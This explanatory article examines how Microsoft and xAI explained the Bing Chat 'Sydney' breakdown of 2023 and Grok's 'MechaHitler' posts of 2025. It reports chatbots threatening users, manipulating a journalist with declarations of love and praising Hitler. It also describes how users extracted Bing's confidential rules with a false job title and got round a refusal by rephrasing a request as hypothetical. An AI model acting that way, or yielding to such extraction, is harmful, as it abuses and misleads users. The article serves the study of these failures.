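# How Microsoft and xAI explained the persona breakdowns of Bing Chat (2023) and Grok (2025)

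## What Bing Chat and Grok did, and what shapes a chatbot's persona

Microsoft added the chatbot Bing Chat to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It ran on a large language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and could search the web before answering. Within days of its launch, it had threatened several users and declared its love for a newspaper columnist. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, and works inside his social network X, formerly Twitter. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts and called itself MechaHitler.

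Both companies published explanations of what triggered the behaviour. Microsoft blamed very long conversations, which it thought confused the model. xAI blamed a code change that had fed old instructions to the model again, and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. It is harder to judge how much these explanations reveal about the models. That requires the facts of both episodes and some understanding of how a chatbot produces a reply.

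### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and admitted people from a waiting list. By 10 February, according to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*, the press was reporting that users had got the chatbot to print its confidential instructions, which gave its internal codename as Sydney. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, was one of the people who extracted them. He told the chatbot that he was a developer at OpenAI, asked for "the full Sydney document", and posted the reply on Twitter. Five days later, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, he decided to ask the chatbot what it thought of him, after joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of each of them.

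The software developer Willison (2023) reproduced one such exchange in the blog post *Bing*. Von Hagen gave his name and asked what Bing knew about him, what it honestly thought of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing listed his university and his Twitter following, called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety", and accused him of hacking. It then wrote "My rules are more important than not harming you" and, a little later, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It ended by thanking him for using Bing Chat, with a smiley.

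Other outlets printed different wordings of the reply. In TIME's version, Bing Chat calls von Hagen "talented, curious and adventurous" before the warning. In The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, it calls him "a threat to my security and privacy". Von Hagen presumably asked the question more than once, and the replies were hostile despite their different wording, which is some reason to think that the first was not a fluke.

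The argument over the year began on 12 February 2023, when a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. When asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. The user pointed out the contradiction, and Bing then wrongly said it was February 2022 and defended that date in later replies. In one, it suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. Its replies grew harsher, and eventually it wrote "You have not been a good user. I have been a good Bing" and gave the user a choice between apologising, dropping the argument and starting again "with a better attitude". Willison wondered whether the screenshots were a prank, but decided they were probably real because they matched other reports and the poster's history looked ordinary. That is decent evidence, though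 weaker than a full transcript.

A full transcript exists for the third case. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to Bing Chat on the evening of Valentine's Day. He told The Ringer (2023) that the conversation ran for about two hours and 10,000 words, and that he began it because he had seen the screenshots and wanted to find the limits. He asked about the chatbot's abilities and rules, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked about Bing's. *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) reports that the chatbot said it wanted to be free, to be powerful, to ignore the Bing team and to be alive.

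Roose pressed the chatbot to name specific destructive acts. A list appeared, then a stock refusal replaced it. According to the roundup *AI #1*, Roose asked again in hypothetical terms and got his list. When he later asked for a secret, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. He answered that he was happily married, and its reply began "You're married, but you're not happy". By Roose's account, the declarations of love fill the last third of the conversation.

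Near the end of the conversation, Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake. According to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, Bing Chat gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then returned to "I just want to love you". The same model could still give competent shopping advice in a conversation where it was also declaring its love.

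By Friday 17 February Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges and users to 50 messages a day. Bing now refused to answer questions about itself.

### Grok, July 2025

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the holiday weekend, the company also edited Grok's published instructions, telling it, among other things, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them.

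The following Tuesday, 8 July, an X user asked Grok "who is this lady?" about a picture (Gruber 2025, quoting Matt Novak of Gizmodo). Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. It added, "that surname? Every damn time, as they say" (CBS News). Neo-Nazis on X commonly post "every damn time" under Jewish surnames to blame Jews for whatever is being discussed.

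The identification was almost certainly wrong. In *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, NPR traced what looked like the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods, and found no sign that the account Grok had tagged belonged to the woman in it. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, cites a *Rolling Stone* report that the account belonged to a troll and had called the dead children "future fascists".

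When users asked Grok what it had meant about the surname, it made its meaning explicit, claiming that people with such names "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, posted that he was delighted. A user replying to Torba's post asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". When asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. NPR also found neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users getting it to write violent rape narratives.

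The name MechaHitler comes from a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. JNS's *After posting support for Adolf Hitler, Musk takes Grok AI offline* quotes one Grok post that read, "Embracing my inner MechaHitler is the only way". PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) describes other posts that used the name alongside praise of the "white man". A later Grok post called the episode "pure satire".

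NPR reported that by Tuesday afternoon Grok seemed to have stopped answering in text. For a while it replied only with images, and then those stopped too. This doesn't fully match Czopek's account, which includes a text post from around 6 p.m. Eastern that blamed "an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. That explanation is poor evidence about the cause because the chatbot generated it. At about 7 p.m. the account posted a statement that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it. The company deleted the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day. On 9 July it released a newer model, Grok 4, as it had planned before the incident.

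### How a chatbot's reply comes about

A large language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only a piece of a word). Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Write *w* for the weights, *c* for the context, meaning all the text the model receives before it starts to write, and *y* for a reply of *n* tokens. Then:

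P_w(y | c) = P_w(y₁ | c) × P_w(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P_w(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Apart from chance in sampling, anything that shapes what the model writes has to act through the weights *w* or the context *c*. Developers set *w* in training, and it stays fixed during a conversation, but each conversation has a new context.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, so it learns to continue text such as arguments, love letters, forum abuse and stories about rebellious computers. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that Grok's output did not surprise him because models begin with unfiltered online data. Willison made a similar guess about Bing Chat, whose gloomier replies read to him as if the model had taken in too much bad science fiction.

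Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples or on feedback about its replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. People dispute how deeply this training changes the model. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that it only puts a smiling mask on something that stays alien underneath. For Grok, X says that human reviewers called AI Tutors review and curate data sets. It also tells users that their public posts and their exchanges with Grok may be used for training and fine-tuning.

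The system prompt is the first part of the context. Microsoft called it the metaprompt, and Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) gives an innocuous sample line about using the user's preferred language. The longer document that von Hagen extracted included instructions that responses be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and that Sydney not disclose its codename, and it described the rules as "confidential and permanent". A system prompt is quick to change. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that editing it can alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update of the model, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that a single sentence can be enough. However, a system prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it, because the model receives it as more text to condition on. Von Hagen got the rules, including the codename, by typing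 a false job title.

The system prompt is followed by the earlier turns of the conversation, including the chatbot's own replies. A model like Bing's had no other record of the conversation, so each reply became evidence about what sort of text came next. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, noticed this effect when he tried to reproduce the strange behaviour. Pasting in other people's prompts never seemed to work. He had to build up to Sydney over several messages, and if one of them set off a web search, the dry search answer tended to bring back the ordinary Bing persona. He concluded that the most recent answer had the most influence. This was one person's impression from a couple of hours of use, but it fits the way the context works.

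The last influence on a chatbot's persona is the material it retrieves, which is web pages for Bing and both X posts and web pages for Grok. Microsoft calls basing replies on such material "grounding", and does it to make them more accurate. Grounding also adds text written by strangers to the chatbot's context.

Filters are separate from these influences. They check text after the model has written it, changing what the user can read without changing the model. They explain why the list in Roose's chat disappeared.

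### One message through each product

When von Hagen questioned Bing, a component called the Orchestrator, described in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, turned his message into search queries. Willison's copy shows two, "Marvin von Hagen" and "Bing Chat". The system then sent the model his message, the metaprompt, the search results and any recent history. There was probably no recent history, since the reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting the metaprompt reserved for the start of a conversation.

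Much of the reply can be traced to those inputs. Von Hagen's biography and the news that he had tweeted the rules came from the search. The metaprompt supplied the phrase "confidential and permanent" and, nearly word for word, a passage about performing tasks with a disclaimer or summarising results harmlessly. The most notorious line answered von Hagen's question about which mattered more, the rules or not harming him. The inputs do not obviously account for the hostile stance. The leaked document contains no instruction to regard anybody as an enemy or to threaten to report them to the authorities. The retrieved pages may have contained something hostile, but the screenshots do not show them. If they did not, the stance came from the model's weights, as a likely way to continue a text in which somebody with secret rules meets the person who leaked them.

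"Who is this lady?" reached Grok through a post on X, where users call the chatbot by typing @grok, an option that heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported in March 2025. The question meant almost nothing by itself, so the model needed the picture and the post it was attached to. The system prompt came before these and included the new line about political incorrectness and, by xAI's later account, some older lines that the code change had restored. Grok could also choose to search public posts on X, which is one way it could have found the troll account and its "future fascists". The sneer about the surname might have come from posts Grok retrieved or from its training on years of them, but the public record doesn't show which.

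Bing Chat and Grok differ most in who else was writing in the conversation. Bing Chat answered one person in a private window, so apart from the metaprompt and the search results, everything in its context came from that user or from Bing Chat itself. A long context meant that one person had kept the conversation going, as Roose did for two hours.

Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, sampled 41,735 exchanges with Grok on X from August to November 2025. For context, they collected up to four posts for each exchange: Grok's reply, the post that called on it, the post that one was replying to, and the post that opened the thread. Three different people may have written the last three. Someone can call on Grok for the first time late in a quarrel between strangers, and the model then starts from a context full of other people's anger. People do bring Grok into disputes. Fact-checking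 requests were more common deep in threads, and the roles Mei and colleagues list for Grok include an arbiter of disputes and an adversary who opposes a user. They contrast these roles with the way people use chatbots in private. Their sample postdates the July episode and involves Grok 4, so it describes the setting better than the model that failed.

The setting also let one bad reply lead to others. Half of the Grok replies in that sample had 20 views or fewer after two days. Many more people saw the Steinberg reply, and some of them wrote the next prompts. The user who asked about historical figures did so under Torba's post, where Torba's followers could see it.

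### Persona, disposition and trigger

A persona is the character a chatbot presents: its name, its tone, the values it states and the way it treats people. It is a pattern in the model's output, and developers try to choose it. Microsoft used its metaprompt to ask for an engaging search assistant, and X advertises Grok as witty, with "a rebellious streak". But a model can produce more than one persona, as Bing Chat did when it switched from declaring its love for a reporter to helping him shop for a rake.

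A disposition belongs to the model. A drinking glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because fragility is a fact about how the glass is made. Similarly, a model has a disposition towards threats if P_w gives threats an appreciable probability in contexts of some kind. That is a fact about *w*, and it holds even if no user ever supplies such a context.

When a glass falls from a shelf and breaks, the fall is the trigger. For a chatbot, the trigger is the input or change after which the behaviour appears. It changes the chatbot's context but not its weights. "It broke because I dropped it" is a good explanation of the broken glass, and may be entirely honest, but it doesn't explain why a steel mug that fell with the glass didn't break.

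Microsoft attributed Bing Chat's breakdown to long chats, and xAI attributed Grok's to a few lines of instruction about tone. Both are changes in *c*. Naming a trigger doesn't by itself show how fragile the model was, because even a robust model can break down if the trigger is harsh enough. The breakdown is evidence of unusual fragility only if other models withstand the same treatment.

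## Microsoft's explanation that long conversations confused the model

Microsoft first explained the behaviour on 15 February 2023, the day after Roose's conversation, in a few paragraphs of *The new Bing & Edge*, a cheerful blog post about the first week of testing. The company had found that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or out of keeping with its "designed tone". The post also reported that 71% of testers had given the AI answers a thumbs up, that Bing had trouble with live sports scores, and that some people wanted it to book flights.

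Microsoft offered two causes, prefaced with "we believe". Very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and Microsoft was considering a tool for starting a conversation afresh. The model also tried at times to reply in the user's tone, which could lead to a style Microsoft had not intended. The company called this "a non-trivial scenario that requires a lot of prompting" and said most users would never run into it, but it was looking at ways to give them finer control. Microsoft did not mention how the model had been trained.

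Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sounded less sure that same day. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) reports an interview in which Scott said that the length and range of the chat might have contributed to the odd replies. He did not know why Bing had revealed dark desires or declared its love. He offered only a general remark about AI models: "the further you try to tease it down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. (Hallucination is the usual word for a model making things up.) Scott's answer doesn't contradict the blog post, since people often learn when a fault appears before they learn what it is, but it suggests that the post's two causes were early guesses.

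On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and users to 50 turns a day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. After the fifth turn the user had to clear the context by clicking a broom icon, "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft added that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Fortune (2023) reported another Microsoft figure, that 90% had fewer than 15. In a third post, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft wrote that it had set the limits in response to "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model.

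Microsoft correctly used these numbers to show that long chats were unusual. But if 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, 10% had 15 or more. Microsoft did not explain whether a "message" included Bing's replies. If it did, 15 messages make only seven or eight turns. Still, even the 1% with 50 or more messages was a large number of conversations, so most long conversations must have ended without trouble, or at least without complaints. Length was therefore at most part of the trigger, and what people wrote in those long conversations must have mattered too.

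### Losing track of who said what

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, including Bing, gave a more specific account in replies to users on Twitter. Apologising for one argumentative chat, he wrote that long conversations had "a tagging issue" and that the model was "confused who said what". It was therefore just continuing the pattern, since arguing is most likely to be followed by more arguing. In another reply he said users could cause this deliberately by writing very rude or strange things for several turns, until the model "starts predicting what user would say next instead of replying".

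This kind of confusion can come from the text the model receives, whether or not the model has a mind that can be muddled. The software has to mark who wrote each part of that text. If it does this poorly, the text is ambiguous about who is speaking.

In an invented example, a user asks Bing when the local library opens, and Bing says ten. The user objects that it opens at nine, but Bing repeats its answer. The user then writes that Bing is useless and is wasting everyone's time. If every line has a speaker label, the text ends with the label for Bing's next turn, and the model has to write what a search assistant would say to an annoyed customer. That is probably an apology and a second check of the opening hours.

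Without the speaker labels, the conversation is a question about a library, a claim that it opens at ten, a claim that it opens at nine, the first claim again, and an insult. The next line might be the insulted party answering back or the angry party continuing. Either way, it is likely to be hostile, because written quarrels tend to go that way. The model's output appears under Bing's name, so a hostile line will make Bing seem to have lost its temper.

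On Parakhin's account the marks were unreliable rather than absent, so the real case lay somewhere between these two. Let *q* be the probability that the model in effect gives to Bing being the next speaker. Then, with *w*, *c* and *y* standing as before for the weights, the context and the reply:

P_w(y | c) = q × P_w(y | c, Bing speaks next) + (1 − q) × P_w(y | c, user speaks next)

Suppose that, after the quarrel about the library, the next message has a 2% chance of being an insult if Bing is speaking and a 60% chance if the user is. With perfect labels, the model gives a probability of 1 that Bing is speaking (*q* = 1), so the chance of an insult is 2%. If *q* drops to 0.7, the chance rises to 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 19%. These numbers are invented, but a moderate labelling fault could in this way lead a model that is nearly always polite as Bing to insult about one user in five,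 with no change to its weights.

On this account, length matters because each turn is another chance for the model to lose track. If that chance were 2% per turn, the model would lose track at least once in about 10% of five-turn chats, 26% of 15-turn chats and 64% of 50-turn chats. A bad reply then stays in the context and makes another more likely. The risk therefore rises gradually rather than jumping at the fifteenth question, which is roughly where Microsoft noticed the problem.

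Microsoft built a repair for the fault, which is decent evidence that the fault was real. OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023) collects tweets of 18 February in which Parakhin promised a "new response tagging system" to make Bing less confused in longer conversations. The system arrived about six days later. According to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023), Parakhin explained that it "allows the model to disambiguate between different parts of the context", such as the user's words, Bing's own words and the search results. He also said the system had to be in place before Microsoft raised the limit on turns, so the company presumably believed its own diagnosis.

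It is less clear that this fault caused the famous replies. A model that confuses the speakers should sometimes write as if it were the user, or attribute its own words to the user. But "You have not been a good user. I have been a good Bing" identifies both speakers correctly, and so do the declarations to Roose, in which Bing is in love and Roose is married. These replies fit the other half of Parakhin's account, that a quarrel or a scene tends to continue in the way it has been going. That could happen even with perfect speaker labels, because the context would still show a conversation in which Bing argues, and the model could continue it by arguing as Bing.

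Parakhin also described a kind of confusion closer to the one in Microsoft's first post. When people changed the subject, the model tried to continue the previous conversation. Microsoft could have added a step to detect changes of topic, but that meant an extra model run for each message, and the company was short of computing capacity. Roose's question about the rake looks a little like this case, but any confusion about what he was asking did not affect Bing's advice.

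### Copying the user's tone

Microsoft's second cause, tone mirroring, can happen without any confusion. People often answer rudeness with rudeness and secrets with secrets, and a model trained on what people write will tend to do the same, even if it tracks perfectly who said what. In the equation above, *q* stays at 1 and the first probability goes up, because after enough abuse Bing itself becomes likely to write an insult. Better tagging would not prevent this, so Microsoft would have to either make the model less inclined to copy the user or keep such conversations short.

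Roose's transcript is the best place to look for both causes because it is complete. His twelfth message asked Bing what stressed it out. Bing answered that abusive requests made it feel "sad and angry", so the emotional language had started before the fifteenth question. Bing wrote "I want to be alive" in reply to his sixteenth message, just past the fifteen-question point where Microsoft said the risk began.

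In that message, however, Roose asked Bing to tap into its shadow self and be "as unfiltered as possible". Bing agreed, but first warned him that what followed was "not the real me" and "just an experiment". The simplest reading is that the model did what Roose asked. It had evidently not lost track of the question, and it was not copying his tone, since his message was mild and encouraging while Bing talked about destroying things. The long conversation still mattered because it let Roose lead up to the request gradually. Bing might have refused if he had asked in his first message.

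Bing's declarations of love are harder to explain as a reflection of the user's tone. Roose did not ask for them. When he tried to change the subject and said that he and his wife had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, Bing replied that the dinner had been "boring". A model that was reflecting his tone would have become less emotional. The reply is more like Bing's own earlier messages, which had been emotional for an hour and were mostly much longer than Roose's. Those messages were also in the context. If the model was matching any earlier messages by then, it was mainly matching its own, a possibility that Microsoft's post does not mention.

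In a tweet on 18 February, Parakhin wrote that Bing had no "self" because Microsoft had not given it a backstory, and that when people asked it about itself, it hallucinated wildly and was very easy to lead with earlier context. This is plausible. Search results constrain Bing's reply to a question about opening hours, but it has nothing to look up when someone asks about its secret wishes, so the conversation so far has much more influence on the answer.

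In a 2026 interview with Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, Parakhin said it was no accident that "Sydney was Sydney". He said his team had put a lot of effort into "personality shaping", which Microsoft's posts of February 2023 do not mention, and had learned that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because that draws people in. By then he had moved to the e-commerce company Shopify and was looking back fondly, so the details may be off, but he was in a position to know and had little reason to invent the account.

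The two statements can both be true, since a character can have a manner without having a biography, but together they complicate Microsoft's official account. In 2023 Microsoft wrote of replies that strayed from the designed tone, as if it had designed a plain, helpful search assistant. If the design already included some edge, the model had less far to drift, and Microsoft was partly responsible for the drift. Parakhin did not explain whether his team shaped the personality through instructions in the model's context or by training its weights.

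### What the turn limits changed

The five-turn limit restricted the context but left the model unchanged. If the model was likely to write something hostile or lovesick after 16 turns of the right kind on 14 February, it was just as likely to do so on 18 February, but users could no longer reach the sixteenth turn. Parakhin acknowledged that limiting the length was "Not the best way", only the fastest.

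Microsoft responded quickly. Roose told The Ringer that the company first cut conversations to about 11 responses and then to five. In March, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told *60 Minutes* that the chatbot had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of prompting and that engineers had fixed the problem in 24 hours. CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* adds that, according to Smith, the problem was "fixed" partly by limiting the number of questions and the length of conversations. That description is fair for users, who could no longer have the conversation Roose had, but it overstates what changed in the model.

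Five turns is also only a third of the 15 questions at which Microsoft said the trouble began. A limit of ten or twelve would have kept everyone below that mark. Microsoft's posts do not explain why it chose five. It may have wanted a wide margin, or it may have seen bad replies well before the fifteenth question. It may also have wanted to make Bing harder to manipulate. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that users had got round Bing's rules with a series of crafty messages, which is much harder in five turns, and Parakhin wrote that he would relax the limits once Bing had better protection against such tricks.

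Microsoft soon began raising the limits. My TechDecisions dates the first increase, to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, to Tuesday 21 February. By 7 March the limit per conversation was eight turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023). Digital Trends (2023) reported a limit of ten the next day, and OnMSFT (2023) reported 15 on 13 March. The limit rose to 20 at the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023), and to 30 on 1 June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). In September, Search Engine Roundtable (2023) quoted Parakhin as saying "Nobody hits 30" and that the limit now served mainly to slow down bots.

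Within four weeks users could again ask 15 questions in a row, and by the end of March the limit was 20, enough to go past Roose's sixteenth message. Microsoft evidently thought this was now safe. If it was right, something other than length must have changed, which makes it hard to treat length as the whole cause.

Several things had changed. The tagging repair was one. Fortune (2023) noted that Bing had begun to decline questions it used to answer, and it would no longer discuss itself, which ruled out most of Roose's conversation at any length. In release notes from around the beginning of March, Microsoft reported improving chat behaviours that had constrained Bing's responses unnecessarily or made them "appear defensive or adversarial". It also let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies. Parakhin had found it very hard to make Bing both interesting and reliably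 grounded in facts, and the selector passed that choice to the user. When somebody asked him what it changed under the surface, he listed different prompts and "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". (People dispute how much RLHF the original model had received.)

This last change altered the model's weights, so by March many users were probably talking to a different model from the one that had declared its love for Roose. An ablation (a test that removes one change at a time) might have shown whether the tagging, the prompts, the refusals or the new training had the most effect, but Microsoft's posts report no such test. Even after several more updates, OnMSFT was still finding reports on social media of harsh remarks from the chatbot.

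In its April 2023 document on responsible AI, Microsoft wrote that very long chats could produce replies that were "repetitive, unhelpful, or inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone". It called this "conversational drift", listed the limit on turns as its remedy, and said it was still evaluating others. It didn't mention the two causes from February or the tagging fault. "Drift" describes how replies change as a chat goes on, but doesn't explain why. Researchers have since measured something like it in other models. The term is also very mild for some of the behavior it covers, which ranges from repeating itself to telling a man to leave his wife.

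### Whether testing could have found the problem

Microsoft also defended the launch, arguing that only real users could have revealed the problem. In its first post, it wrote that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". Scott went further, telling Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". In the post that raised the limit to six turns, the company wrote that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats, and that it was running a limited public preview to find unusual uses. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of search, told NPR, in the story that WHYY carried, that there were "literally a handful of examples" among testers who by then numbered a million.

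This argument has considerable merit. According to Parakhin, most people used Bing for one to three turns, so tests modelled on expected use would have been short. He wrote that Microsoft did set up the chatbot to attack itself, but that it was less creative than the users and "very nice by default". The waiting list also limited the potential damage, since only a few thousand people had access at first, according to SupplyChainBrain's summary of a *New York Times* report. The preview also did what Microsoft wanted, as users found the fault within days and the company had restricted the product ten days after announcing it.

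Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, accepted part of the argument. He told NPR that a company trying to anticipate every kind of interaction may take so long that competitors release their products first, and that he found it very unclear where to draw the line. He still concluded that Microsoft had not released Bing Chat responsibly, given how many people would use it.

The word "impossible" is hard to defend. Roose needed no special skill or equipment to talk to a chatbot for two hours about its feelings, and a Microsoft employee could have done the same. According to the *Times* report that SupplyChainBrain summarises, researchers knew well that chatbots tend to veer into strange territory. Microsoft's April document also describes ways to look for such behaviour without involving the public. Before the launch, teams of experts deliberately tried to make the system misbehave.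 The company also had a program simulate a user in conversations with Bing, following templates written by its specialists, and had GPT-4 label the results for harmful content.

A simulated user can continue a conversation for 15 turns or 50. Microsoft presents this as an updated version of its testing system, so the document doesn't prove that the company could run such tests in February. But the method doesn't require a million real users first. Mehdi's more modest claim, that laboratory testing has limits, is surely correct. Scott's claim also has a factual problem. Fortune (2023) pointed out that a user in India had complained about an earlier version of Sydney months before Roose's conversation with it.

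## Short chats, earlier trials and unfinished training in the Bing case

Bing Chat threatened von Hagen in reply to what was probably his first question. If long conversations made it hostile, its hostile replies should come late in the transcripts. Microsoft said the trouble arose in chats of 15 or more questions, and even its five-turn limit would not have prevented this reply.

The quarrel over the year took longer to turn nasty. The user asked about showtimes, then asked for the date, then pointed out the contradiction, so Bing was defending its mistake by about the fourth reply. The user sent roughly ten messages, fewer than 15, and Bing's lecture about good users and a good Bing came near the end. A five-turn limit would probably have ended the quarrel while Bing was still only stubborn. If Microsoft was looking at cases like this one, it had a reason to choose five turns rather than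 ten or twelve.

Roose's conversation fits Microsoft's account much better. Bing wrote nothing about wanting to be alive until his sixteenth message. As *AI #1* retells it, Bing called Roose pushy and manipulative and asked him to end the conversation only after he had pressed it for ever worse fantasies. Its declarations of love came later still. Bing also directed some of its worst insults at an Associated Press reporter in what the agency called a long-running conversation. It compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

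The two short cases do not show that length was harmless. Most people asked Bing only a few questions, so even a tiny risk in short chats would produce many incidents. If 100,000 short chats each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hostile reply, and 1,000 long chats each had a 1 in 100 chance, each group would produce about ten incidents, although a long chat would be 100 times as risky. The real rates can't be estimated from famous screenshots, because people share the most startling ones.

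But Bing evidently threatened von Hagen after only a short conversation, so Microsoft's explanation about long chats does not fit his case well. Its other explanation, that the model copies the user's tone, does not fit well either, because his question was pointed but not rude.

### Complaints before the launch

On 19 February 2023, Parakhin wrote that the hostile replies were a surprise. Sydney had been running in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". His team had been focusing on accuracy, security and the usual responsible AI concerns.

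He was mistaken about the feedback. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot "Sidney" was misbehaving. According to The Decoder, the trouble began when Gupta said that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better than Bing's AI, and the chatbot became "very rude". When Gupta threatened to report it to Microsoft, it replied "That is a useless action" and "You are either foolish or hopeless". It also called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed", a phrase that Fortune later brought to a wider audience. Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, wrote that the post showed all the misbehaviour seen in the weeks before he was writing, along with an obsession with an imaginary battle between Sophia and the chatbot's creator.

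Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that a second user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum did not seem to know what the users were talking about and asked whether it was a Bing issue. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for not reading a few forum posts, but thought they should have known that chatbots tend to behave erratically when users provoke them.

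The complaint gives the length explanation only weak support. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* likens the complaint to later reports of Bing going wrong after prolonged use. It also notes that Gupta grew more aggressive, swearing at the chatbot and threatening it. That fits Microsoft's idea that the model copied the user's tone and Parakhin's idea that an argument tends to continue. By Gupta's account, though, the chatbot's rudeness began after a mild provocation, an unfavourable comparison to a robot.

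It matters which model Gupta was talking to. Microsoft told Matsakis that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. According to a *Verge* article copied at TechYes, users in India and China had spotted the bot by the first half of 2021, when it ran on techniques much weaker than OpenAI's. Parakhin described the changes since then as gradual iterations from Turing-Megatron, an older model Microsoft had helped build, to the best model OpenAI had produced.

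If Gupta was talking to OpenAI's new model, that model or a closely related one was already hostile more than two months before the launch. If it was an older Microsoft model, the hostility persisted through a complete change of weights. The cause would then more likely be something Microsoft carried over from one version to the next, such as its instructions or the sample conversations it used for training. The insults' short sentences and paired adjectives resemble the Bing of February 2023, which makes the new model slightly more likely.

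Later reporting makes the new model even more likely. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for their joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft has said that GPT-4 went through this review. However, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell OpenAI's own board. Both accounts can be true if the review followed the test.

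According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam, drawing on a *New Yorker* investigation, also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Board member Tasha McCauley learned of it only informally, after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Researcher Jacob Hilton said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

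None of this proves that Gupta used GPT-4. A review might also have missed the problem, since the board's job included assessing what a model could do, and Gupta had complained about the chatbot's manners. But a review would have given people outside the Bing team a reason to ask what trial users were reporting. Microsoft had already tried the chatbot with real people before the launch, and at least one had written to say what was wrong, although Parakhin and Scott presented the launch as the only way to discover how it behaved with them.

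### The hypothesis that Bing Chat had no RLHF

ChatGPT had been public for more than two months when Bing Chat launched. Users had worked hard to make it misbehave and had got it to break its rules, but it rarely threatened them. Narayanan told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output, so it was "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had decided to remove those guardrails.

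Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, suggested that the guardrails had never existed. He argued this in a comment, which *AI #1* quotes at length, on a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had judged Bing Chat to be misaligned. Branwen hypothesized that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, and that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues without any RLHF.

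In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model good conversations and adjust its weights to make the replies in them more likely. RLHF works on replies the model has written itself, so it can also discourage bad ones. A model trained only on good conversations has no examples of what to do after it has insulted somebody. Gwern called this the DAgger problem, after a method that addresses it by collecting examples from the situations the model gets into.

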